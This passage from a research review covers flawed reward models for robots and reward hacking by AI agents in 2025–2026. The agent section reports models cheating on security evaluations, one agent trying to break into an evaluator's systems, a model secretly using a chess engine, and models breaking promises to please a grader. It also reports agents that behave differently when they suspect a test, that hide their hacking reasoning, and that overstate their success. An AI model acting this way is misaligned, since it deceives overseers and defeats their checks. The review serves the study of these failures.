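Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful videos in two ways. First, they paired videos with different instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and no progress for "clean the pot on the stove". Second, they cut videos short without changing the instruction. Another model then filtered out examples whose scores didn't fit the scale.

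The resulting training set had 45,072 examples, including real failures that human evaluators had scored. Training without the artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller of the two reward models from 0.845 to 1.450 levels on the scale.

They compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose scores people had checked. A selection shows the range:

| Rank | Model | Average error, in levels |
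|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| 4 | RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.607 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Errors also varied widely around the averages, depending on the robot and scene. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of videos and 1.366 on another, and even the winning model had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. This variation matters for a general robot because its owner can't restrict it to scenes the judge scores accurately.

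In the simulator, Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They took reward models at different stages of training, measured their errors on attempts held out from training, and used each one to train policies on three tasks. Accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.83. They concluded that held-out accuracy effectively predicts how well reinforcement learning will work.

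They then trained a real arm on two tasks, with these success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The ranking fits the benchmark, though some differences are small. On the drawer task, the human labels led to 18 successes and RoboReward to 16.

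### Robometer and the wrong object

A time-based progress label makes little sense for a failed attempt, in which the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and move away. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made use of failures by comparing attempts. Their model learned progress and success from demonstrations, and it also learned to pick the better of two videos. One video might show a success and the other a failure, or one might show a different task from the instruction. The researchers also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model to lower its score when a robot undid its work. The training data contained more than a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot.

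The results of this experiment depend heavily on the choice of test. Liang and colleagues used videos from unfamiliar scenes to measure how consistently the score rose over time during successful attempts, and how well the final scores ranked successes, partial successes and failures. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Rises with time | Ranks attempts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
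| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A developer who looked only at the time-based measure would have thought the three models were about equally good. In reinforcement learning, the difference between a success and a failure matters most.

On a real arm, Robometer raised a general policy's success on one task from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues say much of the gap arose because RoboReward frequently gave the maximum score when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. The high score also ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the wrong object and could not go on to pick up the right one.

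### The upper drawer

Robometer made a similar mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. They classed a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

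The arm used a diffusion policy, which produces movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and which had first been trained on demonstrations. Each training run then consisted of 5,040 attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimate, based on eight video frames, of the probability that the task was complete.

Luo and colleagues ran the same training with the simulator's exact measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. This control matters because any training that makes an arm pull harder on handles might open more wrong drawers. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The last four rows give changes in percentage points:

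| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more with Robometer than with the simulator's measure (margin of error 3.8 points). Only the reward differed, so it caused the larger increase.

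The published recipe in the last row subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds Robometer's progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have ended 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for the successes, so the robot would have received a smaller total penalty for them.

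The researchers repeated the comparison with a second starting policy and another drawer layout, this time pairing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among 2,560 pairs, 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes, while 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, so most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that would have failed anyway. That change may be harmless with drawers, but it would matter for a robot fetching medicine, because bringing the wrong medicine is worse than bringing none.

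The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point difference between the last two wrong-object rates is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer runs had at least nine wrong-object failures in 40 trials, while none of the three control runs had more than five.

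### Why the usual checks pass

Engineers commonly check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Here the success rate did rise, so the second check passed.

The first check passed because most failures are easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues measured the chance that Robometer gives a random success a higher score than a random failure. For the starting policy it was 0.850, where guessing would give 0.5. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539, and against all other failures it was 0.914. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 per cent, so the overall figure is

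0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have been zero and the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. With the second starting policy, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more than half the time, and its overall figure was 0.81.

To find the source of the error, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction asked for a cup, nearly all scores dropped to almost zero, so the instruction clearly affected the scores. When it asked for the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and attempts that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but didn't connect the word "top" with the right drawer. The larger RoboReward model made the same error.

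The drawer videos show which drawer opened, so a better view wouldn't necessarily help. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object was a different problem, because the single camera view didn't show whether the hand had grasped it.

### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces attempt τ, and r(τ) is the reward for that attempt, the best policy produces it with probability

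π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Every attempt keeps its original probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With a large β, optimisation is weak and the weights are nearly equal.

Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more frequent if its mean reward exceeds the mean reward of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it becomes more frequent if its mean reward exceeds the mean over all attempts.

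The starting policy's figures show how the rule works. For simplicity, suppose that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same reward, and let 1/β be 2:

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

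The mean reward at the start is 0.32. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but both score well above the mean, so both become more frequent and other failures become less frequent. The actual shares after Robometer training were about 27 per cent successes, 25 per cent wrong-object failures and 48 per cent other failures.

The wrong-object reward only has to exceed the average for this to happen, and the average is low when two thirds of attempts accomplish almost nothing. If the robot already succeeded 90 per cent of the time, with the remaining attempts split evenly between the two kinds of failure, the same rewards would give a mean of 0.616. That is just above the 0.61 for the wrong object, so wrong-object failures would become slightly rarer. Weak policies are therefore more exposed to this fault than good ones, unless the judge scores the wrong object higher than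 the right one.

Strong optimisation, by contrast, favours the attempts with the very highest rewards. In the study with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw the consequence in a simpler set-up, in which they froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that the ordinary check on success would have caught.

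### Three predictions about cubes

Luo and colleagues used a second task to test whether the rule could predict new results, which is more convincing than explaining past ones. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube that was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the rewards for those two outcomes.

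Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. With the similar red decoy, this mattered more than which cube the arm had stacked. The researchers made a prediction for each arrangement before training began:

| Arrangement | Mean reward, decoy stacked | Mean reward, target stacked | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | More decoys | 20% → 69% |
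| Red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, red or blue decoy second | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. Swapping the cubes turned a reward that trained the robot to make mistakes into one that eliminated them. When the researchers used the simulator's record of success as the reward, decoy stacks disappeared in all three arrangements.

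The second row also shows that applying the rule requires judging which attempts compete with each other. The mean reward over all attempts in that arrangement was 0.34, so a comparison with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. The researchers chose the right comparison by studying how the starting policy picked a cube, which might be harder with a less predictable policy.

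### A check and a repair

Engineers can use the rule to check a reward model before any training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, score the attempts with the reward model, and compare the mean scores. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It also flagged Robometer's reward on videos of the physical robot, where the mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 over all attempts.

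Someone must still think of a failure before labelling it. If a robot opened the right drawer but broke its handle, the check would not detect the damage unless an engineer had made that a category. A general robot can fail in many more ways, such as putting the right object in the wrong place or doing two steps in the wrong order, and each would need its own definition.

If the check flags a reward, optimising more gently only slows the increase. The researchers instead changed the images given to the judge, Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the scene in each of the eight frames and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position. Robometer then scores the new images. If a robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the robot now appears to have done nothing.

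This re-rendered reward lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost exactly matching the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69 per cent decoy stacks, the re-rendered reward produced none, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8 per cent instead of 24.2 per cent.

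In one control, Luo and colleagues rendered the scene again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased. In another, they gave zero reward whenever another object had moved more than a millimetre, and successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Nearly every successful attempt had nudged another drawer.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object. It could also hide side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase on the way to the drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before Robometer evaluated the scene. In the drawer task, resetting other objects did no measurable harm when judged against the simulator's measure, which also ignores the other drawers. For a household robot, an engineer would need to add a separate penalty for knocking over the vase.

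The study covers two simulated tasks, with physical trials on only one. Each policy could do a single task and started with a success rate of about 20 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the best fleet policy. In the simpler set-up with the noise selector, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 tests, which covered two reward models and two training algorithms.

### What accuracy predicts

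Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model leads to better learning, while Luo and colleagues found that an apparently accurate one can teach a robot to open the wrong drawer. The results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. The correlation of 0.83 concerns how well the policy does the task. Success also rose in the drawer experiments, but a success rate can't show whether the remaining failures have become worse.

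The correlation also comes from reward models that ranged from untrained to fully trained. It is good evidence that a poor judge produces a worse policy than a decent one, but weaker evidence about the best judges, whose remaining errors may be few but highly rewarded. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models, yet training a policy on its rewards increased wrong-object failures more than it increased success.

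Luo and colleagues compared two predictors of that increase across five drawer runs with the noise selector. The gap between the wrong-object reward and the mean reward correlated with the increase at 0.80, while Robometer's ability to separate successes from wrong-object failures correlated with it at only 0.10. Five runs is a very small sample, but the result agrees with a proof by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low error on training data doesn't guarantee low regret.

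Better training data might remove this fault. Both reward models had learned from videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues drew the wrong instructions from across their collection, so they would often have described a different scene. A reward model can reject "fold the towel" for a video of a drawer without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

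## 2025 and 2026: reward hacking by general-purpose software agents

The most general and autonomous agents trained by reinforcement learning so far are language models that work on a computer, not robots. They read an instruction, run commands, look at the results and continue, sometimes for hours, with nobody checking each step. The same model can repair a program and analyse sales figures. If generality and autonomy make rewards harder to get right, the problem should appear first in these agents.

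Some findings about software agents won't carry over to robots. A robot that needs three minutes for each attempt makes 480 a day, while a company can run thousands of copies of a software agent at once. Motors and gravity also limit what a robot can try. A software agent often works on the same computer as the program that grades it, so it can tamper with its grader more easily than most robots can. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

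Published cheating rates usually come from tests of finished models. The models don't learn during these tests, so the rates measure habits learned in training.

### Cheating on security tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the UK government, tests how well models can hack. An agent must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the scope of the task to take a shortcut. Another language model read the record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat.

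All five models cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone can move a rate by about 3 points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is probably real. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor misses some attempts.

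AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Five models from two companies is a small sample for detecting a trend or ruling one out.

A configuration mistake made one of the tests impossible to solve. The agent working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The mistake was a useful experiment because only a hack can earn a high score on an impossible task.

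Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks and the denominator used. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37 per cent of the passes. Earlier audits of security tests reported cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and in 3.4 per cent of successful runs.

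Human and machine judges can both misread an agent's run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants detectable hacks in ordinary coding tasks. A program can then count how often agents use the planted hacks, but it misses any other hacks.

### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These include a reward hacking test of 20 models, which shows much larger differences. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*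 (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is closer to a side effect, like the robot knocking over a vase, than to tampering, like the robot covering its camera, so the score counts both kinds of behavior.

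An average over 25 scenarios can also be low even if a model cheats often in one of them. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent, but someone who used it mainly for that kind of job would see it cheat 20 per cent of the time.

The low rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are evidence against a simple link between capability and hacking. If capability alone drove hacking, these models should be among the worst in the table. But the table can't isolate the effect of capability, because companies that build a stronger model usually also change how they train it not to cheat. In 2022, Pan and colleagues instead held the flawed reward fixed and changed the size of the network.

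Other comparisons disagree on whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models, and the ImpossibleBench benchmark gave the same result, except for the Claude models. Each exception covers one company's models, which fits AISI's suspicion about training methods. *SpecBench*, however, found smaller gaps in stronger models. Rankings also change with the test. The evaluator METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test set-up, but that model came second of five in the AISI tests.

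Reward hacking may appear to have declined partly because newer models can solve more of the test tasks honestly. Suppose an agent cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and never cheats on the others. If it can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark, it cheats on 20 per cent of the tasks. A successor with the same habit that can solve 98 per cent cheats on only 1 per cent, but the rate returns to 20 per cent when users give it harder work, of which it can solve 60 per cent. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that didn't hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions of them.

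None of this rules out a phase transition either, because the rate of reward hacking could be low in today's models and still rise in a model that can find hacks they can't.

### Did the agent know it was cheating?

When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. This raises the objection that evaluators may be mistaking confusion about ambiguous instructions for misconduct.

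Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested the objection with chess. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra stated that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the computer. The model used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed in its final answer that it had used an engine.

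But "your ability" could reasonably include the ability to use tools, especially for a model whose developers trained it to use them. Hoang therefore linked a short definition, which explained that the phrase meant the model's own knowledge and reasoning but didn't mention engines. The model read it and used the engine in none of five games. Hoang then searched for the smallest change that worked:

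| Wording | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", undefined | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

When the instructions included "your own reasoning", the model lost nine games and won one. It understood the instruction and gave up nearly all the available score to follow it, which an agent that wanted a high score above all else would not do.

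The experiment involved only one model and one game, and stating the rules doesn't always work so well. Kouremetis told models to solve the security tasks legitimately, then listed the banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. They also moved from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after the warnings, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one extra case changes a rate by about 4 percentage points.

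Older models responded even less to instructions not to cheat. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 work in which agents hacked in 80 per cent of attempts, both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. When told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, they hacked in 95 per cent. Ambiguous instructions can't explain those figures, so ambiguity seems to account for only some reward hacking.

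NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, argues that only the evaluator's intent counts when the aim is a valid measurement, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model intended. Similarly, a cleaning robot that leaves the floor dirty has failed, whatever it intended. Testing whether an agent will knowingly break a rule, however, requires a clear rule.

The commenter Brendan Long replied that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, whereas a user needs to know beforehand that the agent will do what they intend. Hoang tested 41 wordings, three times each, before choosing five for the longer test. Someone making a single request for a household robot to tidy up won't test different wordings first.

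### Gridworlds rewritten as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the effects of training on a flawed reward, which tests of finished commercial models can't show. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Environments with a flawed reward keep two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. The prompt contained a map made of symbols, identified the agent's symbol and listed the possible moves, but didn't describe the goal.

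The first tests used four large models that had not been trained on the tasks. In Tomato Watering, an agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed score but 3.4 on the hidden one. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a region where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. All four models tended to take the short route, and their observed scores exceeded their hidden scores by 13 to 17 points.

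Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but some of it looks more like ignorance. The models took the short route even when the supervisor was there to penalise them, which an agent exploiting the supervisor's absence wouldn't do. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one arrow tile for reward instead of completing laps, much like the boat in CoastRunners. This was a poor policy rather than a successful hack, because it earned less reward than the intended behaviour. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the observed score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1.

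The hidden score of Qwen3-235B-Instruct in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22 when the prompt asked it to complete laps, the intended goal. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores and showed no comparable gap between them. These are approximate scores after training:

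| Environment and model size | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

The gap between the two scores appeared at every model size, so training on the flawed reward produced it. The largest model's results don't fit a simple relationship between capability and the gap, because in Absent Supervisor it did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on both scores while the gap stayed at about 15 points. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the largest model's runs on these two tasks early for lack of money.

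They blame poor exploration. In their account, a language model is competent enough to find a nearby reward quickly, so it settles on that and never tries anything else. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this in Absent Supervisor, and a longer memory of past moves didn't help. A bonus for randomness either changed nothing or made the model incoherent. In Boat Race, though, better exploration might not have been enough. The loop earned about 22 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned about 24, so a model that discovered laps would have gained little extra reward by switching to them.

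A high hidden score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, but it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

### The grader or the developer

An agent can also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Turner objects that training doesn't necessarily make an agent seek reward, but some agents may still do so. Ordinary tests can't show which agents do, because an agent that pursues its developer's goals and one that seeks the grader's approval act the same way whenever the grader approves of what the developer wants.

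*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI, sets what a user asks for against what a grader rewards. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

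To measure this tendency, researchers changed what two copies of a model believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both sets described only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't just imitate behavior they had read about.

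Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. The researchers repeated this at an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
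|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was therefore honest mainly when it thought the grader wanted honesty. The developer's supposed wishes were the opposite of the grader's in both cases, and the model mostly ignored them.

The test had to give two parties conflicting wishes because a model can infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early version, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

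Højmark and colleagues checked the improved method on three models, each trained to please one party (the user, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also measured preferences between neutral coding styles, averaged over 14 coding tests. During o3's training, the tendency to side with the grader grew, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

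The promise test has some weaknesses. Both sets of documents made the early model much more honest, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. The early model may also have been worse at applying what it had read. The results concern unfinished models in coding tasks, not the models OpenAI released.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) notes that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded. However, training on hacks can strengthen reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second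 model, Kimi K2.5, shifted much less after similar training, apparently because it had not learned to hack as thoroughly.

Other motives could produce similar behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models whose goal is to have each separate action reinforced, and models whose goal is to be deployed, whatever their reward. A model whose goal is deployment might side with the developer in a test like this one, since the developer decides which models to deploy.

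A robot policy that only turns camera images into movements probably has no concept of a grader, so it can't try to win a grader's approval. Whether a system seeks that approval becomes relevant to robots when a general language model plans their work.

### Agents that recognise a test

Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through training because stating them in the prompt can reveal that the model is being tested. They quote a model's statement that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that such gaming happens but not how often.

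Test awareness makes low cheating rates hard to interpret. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 30 per cent otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of evaluation runs, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 3.9 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of runs in real use, the rate there will be 27.1 per cent. Gray Swan's low figures may reflect a real improvement, this effect or both.

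AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. An agent might also cheat more when it believes it is in a test, because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

Evidence from real use avoids the problem but is harder to judge. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. The study found high rates of both, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts in one collection contained a severe case. Gray Swan and AISI counted different behaviours, so their rates can't be compared with Transluce's.

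Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal-activity monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished easily hacked environments from others, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. Relying on written reasoning alone is risky because, as Rogero notes, penalising a model for reasoning about hacks can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep hacking.

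### When one hack affects other work

If a vacuum robot learns to dump its dust, its owner can correct the one reward responsible. In a general agent, a flaw in the reward for one task may also affect behaviour in others. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

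This gives Dewey's principle a mechanism that the arguments of 2014 to 2016 did not emphasise. If an agent trains on 1,000 tasks and each reward has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hack that the agent will find, it will learn to cheat on about ten of them. If a separate robot learned each task, only those ten robots would go wrong, but a single general agent could carry the cheating over to the other 990 tasks. It might also learn not to cheat from the 990 sound rewards, and the low hacking rates of some new models show that hacking needn't dominate.

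Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model then learned to treat hacking as following instructions rather than breaking them, and its other bad behaviour became less common. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work found gaps in it. The method also doesn't fix the original fault, because the model can still earn reward without doing the intended task.
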